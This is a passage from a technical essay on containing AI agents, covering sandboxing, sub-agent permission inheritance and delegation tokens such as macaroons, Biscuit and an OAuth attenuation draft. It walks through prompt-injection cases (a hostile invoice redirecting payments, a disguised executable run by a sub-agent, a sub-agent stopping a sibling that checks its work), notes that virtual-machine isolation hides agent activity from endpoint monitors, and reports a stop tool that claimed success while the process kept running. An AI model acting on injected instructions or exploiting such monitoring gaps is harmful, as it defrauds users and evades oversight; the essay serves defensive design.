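In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop (the software that sends context to the model and carries out its tool calls). This had a security advantage over Claude Code because no component had the authority to exempt a command from the virtual machine's restrictions. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user might get it to run one unsandboxed.

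The drawback was that if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed a database or other program on the user's computer.

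Anthropic judges that moving the loop out of the virtual machine had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and addresses the agent's code can reach. That seems right for the code, but the virtual machine would no longer contain the damage from a flaw in the loop itself. Moving the MCP servers probably matters more. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, so a malicious server is outside the virtual machine from the start, and administrators have to decide which servers to allow.

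Anthropic made a similar change in a service that runs long tasks for customers. *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) explains that the loop, the session's history and the agent's code originally shared one container. If the container crashed, the session was lost. The container also held credentials, so an injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. The loop now runs outside the container, so a crash only makes a tool call fail, and Claude can ask for a new container.

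The separation also reduced startup time. Previously, every session waited for a container, even if it never ran any code. Now the loop starts a container only when Claude calls for one. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by about 60%, and the wait at the 95th percentile, which only one session in twenty exceeds, fell by more than 90%.

Jing and colleagues find several recent research designs that also separate the model from the place where its actions run. But Perot and Chen argue for putting the loop inside a sandbox when the agent is allowed to rewrite its own code and settings. Such an agent effectively has full control of its own software, so they keep only the security rules and the credentials outside, where the agent can't change them. So whether the loop can safely stay on the host depends on whether anything the agent does can alter it.

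### Isolation also hides activity from security software

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't see what Claude was doing. The software runs on the host, where the virtual machine appears as a single opaque process, so the isolation that contains Claude also prevents the software from monitoring it.

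Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring. The accounts department could learn that a hostile invoice had taken over the reader only after the reader had passed on a false account number. Live monitoring is possible in some sandboxes, such as gVisor, which handles the system calls of the code inside it and has a feature that can check those calls for signs of compromise. A company has to set up such monitoring separately, and its existing security software won't do it.

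### IsolateGPT, an early design

The idea of giving each part of an agent system its own isolated model predates these products. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applied it to assistants such as ChatGPT, which had begun to support apps from outside developers. The apps shared one model and one context, so a malicious app's instructions could change how the model used another app.

IsolateGPT has a central hub and a separate "spoke" for each app. A request that needs two apps goes through these steps:

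1. The hub receives the request, and a model in the hub plans which app should handle it.
2. The hub starts a spoke for that app. The spoke is a restricted process with its own instance of the model and its own memory.
3. If the spoke needs help, such as a file from a cloud drive, it asks the hub for that function. It doesn't learn which app will provide it.
4. The hub supplies a fixed format for the request and the reply, and passes each on if the user agrees.

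Ordinary code carries the messages between hub and spokes, so hostile text can't make it break the rules. In one demonstration, a ride-hailing app instructed the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare. The attack worked in a version without isolation but failed in IsolateGPT, because the app's instructions reached only its own model.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks, using GPT-4 in both versions. Without isolation, 20.2% of them succeeded, and the model resisted many of the others. With isolation, an attack could succeed only if the user permitted it. In 7.6% of cases the attack reached a permission request, and each request carried a warning.

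The result depends on users refusing when warned, which Wu and colleagues assumed but did not test. Claude Code's approval figures give some reason to doubt this assumption, although they concern routine requests rather than explicit warnings. The perfect warning rate is also less impressive than it looks because every case in the set was an attack, so a system that warned about everything would have scored the same.

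Isolation made the assistant slower but not less capable. On tasks where apps had to work together, both versions gave the right final answer 95% of the time. The extra time was under 30% for about three-quarters of the queries, but tasks that used several separate apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. Nearly all the extra time on those tasks went on planning and retrieving memory, because each model had to work out from scratch what the user wanted and what information it needed. In a sample of the queries, the isolated version cost 1.85 times as much.

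IsolateGPT was designed only to stop an attack on one app from spreading to others. It was not meant to protect an app from the content it reads, so a hostile email could still take over the email app.

### One sandbox for the system, for each sub-agent or for each task

A single sandbox around the whole invoice system is the simplest choice. It protects the rest of the company's machines, but the reader and payment sub-agents share it, so a compromised reader can still look for the payment credential or change the list of approved suppliers. An attacker who takes over one program gets whatever its sandbox can reach, which is why gVisor's documentation recommends separate sandboxes for different customers.

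If each sub-agent has its own sandbox, a developer can give each one only the access its job requires. The reader can open attachments but has no network access, while the payment sub-agent can reach the bank but can't open attachments. The reader then has no direct way to move money, but one hostile attachment can still affect how the reader processes others. For instance, the attachment might replace the document converter with a program that falsifies the bank details on every later invoice.

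If each attachment gets a fresh sandbox, a program altered by one attachment disappears with its sandbox and can't affect the next. Starting the sandboxes takes little time. A hundred Firecracker virtual machines would take at most about 12.5 seconds to boot one after another, and gVisor sandboxes start in milliseconds. Loading the tools and files usually takes longer than booting, though gVisor can save a prepared sandbox and restore copies of it.

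Perot and Chen go further and recommend sandboxing individual tools. Their example is a malicious video file that refers to other files on the machine, such as the one where Linux stores its encrypted passwords, so that a conversion program copies them into its output. The converter doesn't need to read that file, even if the agent using it does. They describe their own arrangement, with nearly every component in a separate sandbox, as contrived, and would leave trusted code such as a local memory database outside. They didn't manage to give each tool call of one agent its own gVisor sandbox, because gVisor is still hard to build into existing software.

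With more sandboxes, the agent also has more to keep track of. Anthropic says its earlier models couldn't decide where to send work among several environments, which is partly why it began with one container per agent. Its service now lets one agent use many.

A new sandbox doesn't always start clean. Some tasks need files to last between sessions, and according to Anthropic's hosting guide, a hybrid of short-lived and long-running sandboxes needs durable storage. If hostile instructions get into that storage, or into memory that a new sub-agent inherits, they return each time that data is loaded. The reader sub-agent doesn't need lasting storage, so it can have a new sandbox for each attachment. The payment sub-agent needs a record of which invoices it has already paid, and the reader sub-agent should have no way to write to it.

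## What a new sub-agent inherits from its parent

A sub-agent can start in a new sandbox with none of an attacker's files and still have the attacker's instructions in its context. The software that launches a sub-agent sets its context, tools and credentials, and the easiest choice is to copy them all from the parent, the agent that started it. The sub-agent then knows what the task is about, but it also has any hostile text the parent has read and the parent's permissions to act on it.

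### What passes from parent to child

A sub-agent always receives a task. It often receives standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md, a file in which developers explain how agents should work on a project. It may also get the parent's working directory, login credentials, tools and conversation so far, including the results of tool calls.

As in the invoice system, copying either the conversation or the credentials is enough to undo the separation between agents.

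Coding agents commonly give a sub-agent its parent's permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in several permission modes. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, so delegating a task did not reduce access.

Other systems pass on less. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that children in OpenCode inherit only the parent's prohibitions. *Metis* (2026) describes a system that calculates a child's tools from several lists:

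$$T_{\text{child}} = (T_p \cap T_r \cap T_c) \setminus D_r$$

The child gets a tool only if the parent has it ($T_p$), the child's profile allows it ($T_r$) and the call that starts the child allows it ($T_c$). The system then removes any tool the profile forbids ($D_r$). The child never gets more tools than its parent. However, a missing list of allowed tools counts as no restriction, so a developer who writes no lists gives the child every tool the parent has. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

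### A model of agents, roles and memory

Cai and colleagues arrange agents in a tree, with the main agent at the top and exactly one parent for every other agent. Their model gives each new agent a role and a memory setting. Each agent also gets a set of "capabilities", which are named permissions to do things like start a child, stop one or talk to the user, not the unforgeable tokens that the term refers to in operating systems.

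Two more settings determine how long a child lasts and how it works. A session-based agent holds a conversation over many turns, while a task-oriented agent does one job and returns the result.

Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, rules that a secure system must never break:

- **Termination scope:** an agent may stop another only if it has permission to stop agents and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent.
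- **Memory isolation:** a child may have no more of its parent's memory than its memory setting allows.
- **Resource access control:** a child may use no more resources than its role allows.

How strict the rules are depends on the developer's settings. If a developer gives the reader role access to the bank, a reader can make payments without breaking any rule.

### Tests on OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero

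Cai and colleagues tested the rules on OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. They ran version 3.13 in a container with mostly default settings, but turned on command-line access. They assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent and asked how far the damage could spread.

To test memory isolation, researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, and changed the file's contents. When they sent the sub-agent a message containing "popcorn", it read out the new contents. Nobody had told the sub-agent about the rule, so it had inherited a working instruction along with the rest of the parent's conversation.

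The test of resource access used a program disguised as a music file, `payload.mp3`. A sub-agent whose original task had nothing to do with running commands made the file executable, ran it and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw didn't intervene at any step. It gave sub-agents every tool except four for managing sessions. It also added the parent's login profiles to the child's, so a child with no login of its own for a service could use the parent's.

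In the termination example, the main agent started one sub-agent to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and another to update the price every ten seconds. When the first sub-agent was told to stop the second, it did, although the two were only siblings. An attacker could use the same permission to stop a sub-agent that checks the others' work.

The last test was about memory that goes out of date. The main agent read a shared file, found the word SAFE and recorded the file as verified. Meanwhile, a sub-agent changed the word to COMPROMISED, but the record stayed the same. This is a race between two programs using one file, and it could happen even if the sub-agent had inherited no memory.

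These demonstrations don't measure how often such attacks succeed. The testers also gave the instructions directly instead of hiding them in a web page or an email. But the tests show what OpenClaw allowed once an agent was following the wrong instructions. All the attacks worked with five models from other companies, which supports the view that the fault lay in the framework. A more cautious model might refuse to run the disguised program, but OpenClaw would still have permitted it.

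The comparison with Hermes and Agent Zero, two other open-source frameworks, was a review of their designs:

| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Child inherits the parent's full memory | Yes | No, the parent chooses what to include |
| Child's role doesn't limit its tools | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
| Later changes to memory don't reach other agents | Yes | Yes |
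| Child can stop a sibling | Yes | No, because they lack session-based sub-agents |

Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to features that the two frameworks lacked. Neither framework had a rule against a sub-agent stopping its sibling, so a future version that adds long-lived sub-agents could introduce the problem.

### How one sentence reaches every descendant

Suppose every new sub-agent gets a full copy of its parent's conversation, and the orchestrator in the invoice system opens an email that says, "Halden Ltd has a new bank account, ending 4471."

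1. At 9:00, the sentence enters the orchestrator's context.
2. At 9:05, the orchestrator starts a payment sub-agent and a reporting sub-agent. Both now have the sentence, though neither opened the email.
3. At 9:10, the reporting sub-agent starts a child to look up supplier records, and the child gets the sentence too.
4. At 9:15, an employee recognises the fraud and deletes the sentence from the orchestrator's context.
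5. At 9:20, the payment sub-agent reaches Halden's invoice and pays the account ending 4471.

The deletion at 9:15 changed only one of four copies. The payment sub-agent works from the copy it received at 9:05, and its software sends that copy to the model again at every step. Later good instructions don't reach the sub-agent either, such as the employee telling the orchestrator to stop paying Halden.

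Giving a sub-agent only part of its parent's memory helps if the hostile sentence is in the part left out. But the payment sub-agent needs to know where to send the money, so a false account number is likely to be in the part it receives.

A correction sent to the running child may not work either. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, a parent in Hermes can "steer" a child by adding a message to the result of its last tool call. The hostile sentence stays in the child's context, so the model may still follow it instead of the correction. If the child has already written its final answer, the parent learns only that the correction came too late.

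### What the frameworks copy now

Cai and colleagues reported the problems to the frameworks' maintainers before publishing. OpenClaw's documentation from autumn 2026 describes some stricter defaults, but none for credentials.

An ordinary OpenClaw child now starts with a clean conversation, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*. A child attached to a chat thread still gets a copy of its parent's conversation by default, and a session-based child must be attached to a thread. The joke-telling sub-agent was session-based, so it would probably still inherit the popcorn rule unless the developer asked for a clean start. A copied conversation can also contain secrets. When a child runs on Codex, OpenClaw passes on the results of earlier tool calls without masking passwords or keys in them.

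The login fallback hasn't changed. A copy of the documentation from about March 2026, in the OpenClawBot repository, said fully separate logins were "not supported yet". OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* now states that no setting separates an agent's logins from the shared ones.

OpenClaw has tightened some of its rules on sub-agents' tools. Its *Sub-agent tool policy* lists tools that background sub-agents never get, including those for scheduling jobs and messaging other sessions, though the command line isn't on the list. Another rule is now looser. In the version that Cai and colleagues tested, sub-agents didn't get the tool for starting more sub-agents. They now get it by default, down to five levels below the main agent, so a sentence copied from parent to child can spread further.

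Stopping a sibling should no longer work through OpenClaw's own tool, which lets an agent cancel only the sub-agents it controls.

In Hermes, a child gets no conversation history, only the goal and context that its parent writes for it. But Hermes adds the project's instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, to every child's prompt. If an attacker can edit AGENTS.md, the hostile text reaches all the children without passing through the parent's conversation. Children also share the parent's working directory by default, and inherit its API key and credential pool.

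Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work* explains that the model in Hermes can't choose a child's tools, so it can't grant a tool the parent lacks. It also can't give a child fewer tools for a simple task. Hermes removes a few tools from every child, such as those for sending messages and writing to shared memory, but a child that only has to summarise a document can still run code if its parent can.

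Agent Zero's *Multi-Agent Cooperation* describes subordinates that have their own context but can use shared memory, knowledge and skills. If an agent saves the sentence about Halden to shared memory, a subordinate may retrieve it later.

### A registry that fixes permissions at creation

Cai and colleagues propose a remedy for each weakness. They explain how it would have stopped their own demonstrations, but don't report testing it.

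The proposed defense for tools and termination is a central registry. When an agent creates a child, the registry records the permissions for the child's role, and nobody can change them afterwards. An enforcement point, a component outside the model, checks each request against the record and refuses anything not listed. In the test with the disguised program, the sub-agent's role wouldn't have included command-line access, so the attack would have failed at the first step.

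A child under the registry can provably never use more than its role allows. This follows almost directly from the design, provided every action goes through the enforcement point. A child whose role includes a command line can bypass the registry, so it also needs a sandbox.

The registry also relies on the parent to give the child the right role. A compromised parent could start a "payment" sub-agent to read an attachment. Cai and colleagues limit this by forbidding a parent to grant any permission it lacks. A signed token can enforce the same rule without a central list. But under this rule, the orchestrator must have permission to make payments before it can create a payment sub-agent. The same applies to every other permission, so the orchestrator ends up with all the permissions in the system, and the proof covers every agent except the orchestrator.

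For this kind of problem, OpenClaw lets an administrator make an exception so that an agent that isn't allowed to run commands can delegate work to a named coding agent that is. The first agent still can't run commands itself, but an attacker who controls it can ask the coding agent to run something harmful. That makes the coding agent a possible confused deputy.

Fixed roles may also suit real tasks poorly. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that a parent often decides what a child should do only while the system is running, so a role written in advance can't cover every case. It recommends checking the permissions requested for each child against the needs of its task. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that does part of this. Whenever a parent asks to create a child, the system looks up the parent's current permissions and refuses a request that exceeds them instead of trimming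 it. Unlike the design by Cai and colleagues, it allows permissions to change later. A fixed record stops an attacker from adding permissions, but it also stops the user from removing one from a child that has started to misbehave.

A new agent has no children yet, so its permission to stop other agents can't be a list fixed at creation. Instead, the registry has to check each request against the current tree of agents. Cai and colleagues say in one place that the registry would refuse any request to stop a sibling, and in another that it would ask the shared parent. Refusing is safer, because a parent that has read the same hostile text as the requesting agent may approve the request.

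### Memory filtered by role

Cai and colleagues propose dividing the parent's memory into segments labelled, for example, public, task-local or privileged, and giving a child only the segments its role is cleared to see. They assume the popcorn rule would have been labelled as local to the main agent's task, and so would never have reached the joke-telling sub-agent.

This works only if the system labels the segment correctly when writing it, a problem they leave for future work. If the model chooses the labels, the hostile text can influence its choice. Ordinary code could label text by its source instead, but agents constantly combine sources. When the orchestrator writes a summary from the company's supplier list and a stranger's email, the code has to treat the whole summary as untrusted or work out which source each sentence came from.

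Even accurate labels could let the attack through, because they describe how sensitive the text is, not how trustworthy it is. A hostile sentence on a public website isn't secret, so a secrecy filter would label it public and pass it to every sub-agent. To stop the attack, the label would also have to record that the text came from an untrusted source. The payment sub-agent could then accept account numbers only from the company's own supplier list.

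### A log of revoked memory

For children that are already running, Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of memory changes. In the Halden case, the orchestrator would add an entry at 9:15 revoking the segment that contained the account number. Before paying at 9:20, the payment sub-agent would check the log, find the entry and discard the number. Entries can't be deleted, so investigators could later see what had changed and when.

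As defined, the check looks only for revocations. In the shared-file test, the log would contain an update, so the rule would have to cover updates too.

The log works only if somebody notices the hostile text and the child checks the log before acting. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a model might ignore what it finds there, and suggest putting the check in the software that carries out the action. That software would have to identify which segments the action depended on. If the payment sub-agent has already copied the account number into its own plan, revoking the original segment may not affect the plan. Since the parent controls the log, a compromised parent could also revoke a legitimate instruction, such as a limit on payments.

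It may be safer to stop the affected children and start new ones from text that someone has checked. In OpenClaw, stopping them requires an explicit command, because children keep running when their parent finishes normally. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, stopping a parent's run also stops its children and their descendants, but not commands that a child deliberately started in the background. Hermes ends a child's background commands when the child closes, unless the child has handed them to its parent. *Ring-0 by Default* found that Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running.

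## How a capability token limits a sub-agent

A capability token carries permissions with the request, whereas a registry of permissions works only if every enforcement point can reach it. The issuer writes the permitted actions into the token and seals it cryptographically, so an enforcement point with the right key can tell whether anyone has changed it. An orchestrator also needs to make a narrower token for each sub-agent, preferably without contacting the issuer, and the sub-agent must not be able to turn its token back into the wider one.

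### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) solved this problem for web services. A macaroon is a token made of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string of bits. Only someone with the key can compute the result for a new message, and nobody can work out the key from a result.

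Write $H(k, m)$ for the keyed hash of message $m$ under key $k$, and suppose a bank issues a macaroon for payments:

1. The bank picks a random identifier $n$ and computes $s_0 = H(K, n)$, using a root key $K$ that it never shares.
2. The bank adds the caveat $c_1$, "amount at most 5,000", and computes $s_1 = H(s_0, c_1)$. It gives the orchestrator $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$.
3. The orchestrator adds the caveat $c_2$, "supplier is Halden", and computes $s_2 = H(s_1, c_2)$. It gives the payment sub-agent $n$, both caveats and $s_2$, but not $s_1$.

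When the sub-agent asks for a payment, the bank starts from $K$, repeats the calculation and compares the result with $s_2$. It then checks that the payment meets both caveats.

The sub-agent can add a third caveat, because it has $s_2$ as the next key. It would need $s_1$ to remove the second caveat, and $s_2$ doesn't reveal $s_1$. It could add "amount at most 9,000", but the bank requires every caveat to hold, so the limit of 5,000 would still apply. Adding a caveat can only narrow the permission, so the bank never has to compare an old version with a new one.

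A caveat can also require a fresh proof from another service, such as a fraud check. The orchestrator picks a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one for the fraud service and one for the bank. If the fraud service approves, it uses the key to make a second macaroon, which the sub-agent sends with the first. The bank can verify the second macaroon without a relationship with the fraud service, and the proof can expire within seconds.

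Birgisson and colleagues chose keyed hashes mainly for speed. On their test server, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature, the common public-key kind, took 458. A public-key version of the scheme would also need a new pair of keys for each delegation, and generating an RSA pair took 54,000 microseconds. Newer signature schemes generate keys much faster, so this argument is weaker than it was in 2014.

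The tradeoff for that speed is that only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because the key that verifies it can also create one with any permissions. If the bank shared $K$ with ten tool servers, an attacker who took over one of them could issue unlimited payment tokens. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it unless a caveat ties it to, say, one network address.

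### Biscuit replaces the shared key with signatures

Biscuit, an open-source token format, also supports adding restrictions but uses public-key signatures. A private key makes the signature, and the matching public key can only check it.

The issuer signs a first block, which lists the token's rights, together with a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes a new block of checks, generates another pair of keys, and uses the private key it received to sign the new block and the new public key. A verifier with the issuer's public key can check each signature from the first block to the last. The next holder can't remove the last block and extend the token from the one before, because that requires the private key that signed the removed block. According to Biscuit's specification, the previous holder should have destroyed that key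 after using it once. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can extend it.

In an example from Biscuit's documentation, the first block grants permission to read and write one file, read a second and write a third. Adding a check that allows only reading the first file increases the token's size from 249 to 385 bytes. A request to write to the first file now fails, although the original block still grants that right. A dishonest holder might add a block claiming a new right, but the verifier looks for rights only in the first block.

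The checks are written in a version of Datalog, a logic language, so they can depend on the time, the caller's address or whether a user belongs to an organisation. Every verifier therefore needs software that can evaluate the language.

### A server that issues every narrower token

In OAuth, an agent usually has to request a narrower token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), often called RFC 8693, defines the procedure. The agent sends its current token to the authorization server and specifies the service it wants to call and the access it needs. The server validates the token and issues a new one. In the paper's example, the new token lasts one minute.

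This lets the company apply its current rules to each delegation in one place. But an orchestrator must make a network request whenever it starts a sub-agent that needs a token, and it cannot delegate while the server is down.

After the exchange, renewing the old token doesn't extend the new one, and revoking the old one need not cancel the new one. The new token can list the agents the permission passed through. But Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, points out that a service must consider only the current agent when it decides on access, so the rest of the list is just a history. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add that the list omits the restrictions applied at each step, and that the authorization server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. A tool server therefore can't tell from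 the token whether a sub-agent has less access than its parent, and has to trust the authorization server.

### The attenuating-token draft

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format for agents that lets each holder derive a narrower token offline and any enforcement point check the result. The format fits into OAuth and needs the authorization server only for the first token. The proposal cites *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes delegation capability tokens and argues that each delegation should explicitly transfer authority, responsibility and trust, within a limited scope.

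Niyikiza's document is an Internet-Draft, which is a working paper and not a standard. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which has built an implementation, so the company has an interest in the draft's success. Version 01 is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December 2026. It was still the version Asor cited in September.

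Suppose that at 9:00 the accounts department's authorization server gives the orchestrator a root token, the first in a delegation chain. At 9:05 the orchestrator derives a child token from it for the payment sub-agent.

| Field | Meaning | Orchestrator's root token | Payment sub-agent's child token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jti` | Unique identifier | R1 | P1 |
| `iss` | Signer | The authorization server | Fingerprint of the orchestrator's key |
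| `iat`, `exp` | Issue and expiry times | 9:00, 10:00 | 9:05, 9:15 |
| `cnf` | Holder's public key | The orchestrator's | The payment sub-agent's |
| `del_depth` | Number of delegations so far | 0 | 1 |
| `del_max_depth` | Most delegations allowed | 2 | 2 |
| `par_hash` | Hash of the parent token | None | Hash of R1 |
| `authorization_details` | Permitted tools and arguments | `pay`: any of 20 suppliers, €1 to €5,000; `read_ledger` | `pay`: any of 3 of those suppliers, €1 to €500 |

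Arguments are the values the agent supplies with a tool call, here the supplier and the amount. Without contacting the server, the orchestrator's software fills in the child token, leaves out the tool for reading the ledger, and signs it with the private key that matches the public key in R1.

The token has no field for the user's name. Niyikiza leaves it out because nothing in the chain would prove the name was correct, and any agent along the way could write in any name. The bank can connect a payment to a key, but the company has to keep its own record of whose key it is.

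### Six rules for a valid chain

Niyikiza defines six invariants. An enforcement point must refuse the whole chain if any of them fails:

1. The parent's holder must have signed the child token.
2. The depth must rise by exactly one at each delegation and stay within the maximum, which a child can lower but not raise.
3. A child token can't outlive its parent or have an earlier issue time.
4. A child token can't permit anything that its parent doesn't.
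5. A child token must contain the hash of its parent.
6. The agent making the call must prove that it has the private key for the last token in the chain.

The fourth rule limits what a sub-agent can do. Let $C(T)$ be the set of all calls that token $T$ permits, where a call is a tool together with its arguments. Then every delegation must satisfy

$$C(\text{child}) \subseteq C(\text{parent})$$

If payments are in whole euros, R1 permits 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 different payments, and P1 permits 3 × 500 = 1,500 of those.

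The two sets may also be equal. An orchestrator can pass on all its permissions and still produce a valid chain, so the format allows narrowing but doesn't require it. A careless developer could use these tokens and still end up with the full inheritance that *Ring-0 by Default* found in coding agents.

At 9:07 the payment sub-agent asks to pay €420 to Halden, one of its three suppliers. The enforcement point permits the call.

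At 9:08 hostile text leads the sub-agent to try to pay Halden €4,800. The enforcement point refuses the payment. R1 would have allowed it, but the enforcement point checks each call against the last token in the chain, which is P1, and P1's limit is €500.

The attacker then tries to widen the permission. Editing the limit in P1 fails because the orchestrator's signature no longer matches. So the attacker has the sub-agent derive a third token from P1, with a limit of €5,000, the correct hash, a depth of 2 and an expiry time of 9:15. The sub-agent signs it with its own key, so the signature is genuine. The enforcement point still rejects the chain because €5,000 is more than the €500 limit in P1. If the orchestrator had lowered the maximum depth to 1, the sub-agent couldn't have derived any valid token. Niyikiza warns against setting the maximum depth too low, since developers who can't derive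 a narrower token may be tempted to reuse a broad one.

The sub-agent in this example names a supplier, and the payment tool looks up the bank account in the company's own records. If the tool instead took the account number as an argument and the token allowed any value, the sentence about Halden's new account would still lead the sub-agent to send €420 to the thief, and the token would permit the call. The enforcement point checks the arguments, but the tool has to match the supplier's name to the right account.

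### How an enforcement point compares two permissions

A macaroon never needs this comparison, because the old caveats stay in force. In the attenuating-token draft, each token restates its permissions in full, so the enforcement point must check that the child's permissions are narrower than the parent's. It usually can't do this by listing every permitted call, because an argument such as the text of a search query has endless possible values. Niyikiza therefore allows only certain kinds of constraint and gives a rule for each.

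| Constraint | Values it accepts | How a child can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | One value | It can only repeat the value |
| `one_of` | Any value on a list | Remove values |
| `not_one_of` | Any value not on a list | Add values to the list |
| `range` | Numbers between two bounds | Move the bounds inward |
| `contains` | Lists that include certain items | Require more items |
| `subset` | Lists made only of allowed items | Allow fewer items |
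| `wildcard` | Anything | Use any other constraint |
| `all` | Values that meet every nested constraint | Add constraints or tighten them |
| `any` | Values that meet at least one nested constraint | Remove constraints or tighten them |

An issuer can define a range with just a maximum or just a minimum. A maximum of €5,000 with no minimum also permits negative payments, which some payment tools might treat as refunds.

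A child can sometimes use a different type of constraint from its parent. It can replace a list of three suppliers with one of them, or a range with one number inside it. The enforcement point must refuse every combination of constraint types that the rules don't list, including some that are safe. For example, if the parent permits any supplier except Corvin, a child that permits only Halden is narrower, but the enforcement point must still refuse it. The orchestrator would instead have to keep the form "any supplier except" and add more names.

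Refusing safe combinations is inconvenient, but it keeps the comparison simple enough for two separately written programs to reach the same answer. Developers can register new kinds of constraint, such as one that keeps a file path inside a folder, if they supply a comparison that always finishes and never accepts a child constraint that allows more than its parent. An enforcement point that doesn't recognise a constraint must refuse the call.

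Niyikiza calls this comparison the novel part of the design and says that an enforcement point which gets it wrong provides no containment. A formal check of the rules was still under way in June 2026, but an automated search had found no counterexample among cases with up to eight constraints and eight values. This is encouraging because mistakes in such rules often show up in small cases, but the search doesn't prove the rules correct for larger cases or test the code that a particular company runs.

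### Why a child keeps the same argument names

If a token constrains any argument of a tool, the enforcement point refuses calls that omit an argument named in the token or add one that isn't. The issuer considered a particular form of call, and a different form might do something unexpected.

A child token therefore can't add or drop an argument name. Suppose the orchestrator adds a third argument, `reference`, with a strict limit on its contents. The child would then permit only calls with three arguments, while R1 permits only calls with two. No call would be in both sets, so $C(\text{child})$ would not be a subset of $C(\text{parent})$, even though the change looks like a further restriction.

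Dropping `amount` fails for the same reason. It could also be dangerous, because a payment tool that receives no amount might pay the supplier's whole outstanding balance.

An issuer who wants to leave an argument free must name it and give it a wildcard. The core design doesn't allow optional arguments, which will be awkward for tools that have many.

The rule has one exception. If a parent token lists a tool with no constraints, it permits any arguments, and a child may introduce names. R1 lists `read_ledger` this way. This is convenient for a tool that takes no sensitive arguments, but an issuer who forgets to constrain `pay` permits every payment.

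### The hash that ties a child to one parent

A signature shows which key made the child token, but the orchestrator may use one key for several root tokens. Suppose it also has R2, a token for overdue invoices with similar suppliers and limits, which the finance director approved separately. Someone could take P1, which the orchestrator derived from R1, and present it as a child of R2. The signature would be valid, and the depth, times and permissions could be consistent with R2.

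This would attach the payment to the wrong approval in the company's records, and cancelling R1 might no longer stop the payment, although the sub-agent still couldn't pay more than P1 allows. The field `par_hash` prevents the substitution. It contains a hash of the exact text that the authorization server signed in R1, calculated with the standard function SHA-256. R2 has different text, so its hash is different.

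### Proof of possession and repeated requests

Tokens in an agent system are easy to copy because they can pass through a model's context, a tool's output or a message between agents. Niyikiza therefore requires the holder to sign a short statement for each call. The statement contains a new random identifier, the time, the token's identifier, the tool's name and all the arguments. It can also specify the intended enforcement point.

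Someone who finds P1 in a log can't use it without the payment sub-agent's private key. Someone who intercepts the signed request for €420 can't change the amount to €480, because the signature covers it.

An eavesdropper might still send the same request again. The enforcement point accepts statements up to about 30 seconds old or 30 seconds ahead of its clock, so a captured one could work for roughly a minute. Repeating a file read does little harm. For payments and other actions with side effects, the enforcement point can still check the chain offline, but it must also keep a record of the identifiers it has accepted and refuse repeats. If a bank has several enforcement points, they must either share that record or require each statement to name the one enforcement point it is meant for.

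None of this stops a compromised sub-agent that can still get its calls signed, because it can request a new payment with a new identifier and a valid signature.

When Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden (2026) asked why it didn't use macaroons. Adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the previous key, so the recipient can't recover the wider permission. In Niyikiza's scheme, the parent token stays valid and the sub-agent must receive a copy of it in the chain, so the scheme needs a way to stop the sub-agent from presenting the parent token instead.

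Niyikiza replied that the sub-agent would need the orchestrator's private key to use the parent token. The parent token stays valid on purpose, because an orchestrator often derives several child tokens and keeps making its own calls. Tokens are also meant to work across organisations, where an enforcement point shouldn't need to share a secret with the issuer.

The reply holds as long as the keys stay separate. If the sub-agent can read the orchestrator's key from a file, it already has the parent token and can use all of that token's permissions. Macaroons don't avoid this entirely, since a sub-agent that can read the orchestrator's files could steal the wider macaroon.

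### The order of checks

The enforcement point receives the tokens in order, from R1 to P1, with the requested call and the signed statement. It goes through the following checks and refuses the call at the first failure:

1. It checks that the chain isn't empty or too large, and that no token appears twice.
2. It verifies the root token's signature against a public key that it already trusts, then checks the token's fields.
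3. For each child, it verifies the signature with the key named in the parent. Then it checks the depth and times, compares the permissions, and checks the hash.
4. It checks that the number of tokens matches the depth of the last one.
5. It compares the requested tool and arguments with the last token.
6. It verifies the signed statement and checks that the tool and arguments in it match the actual call.

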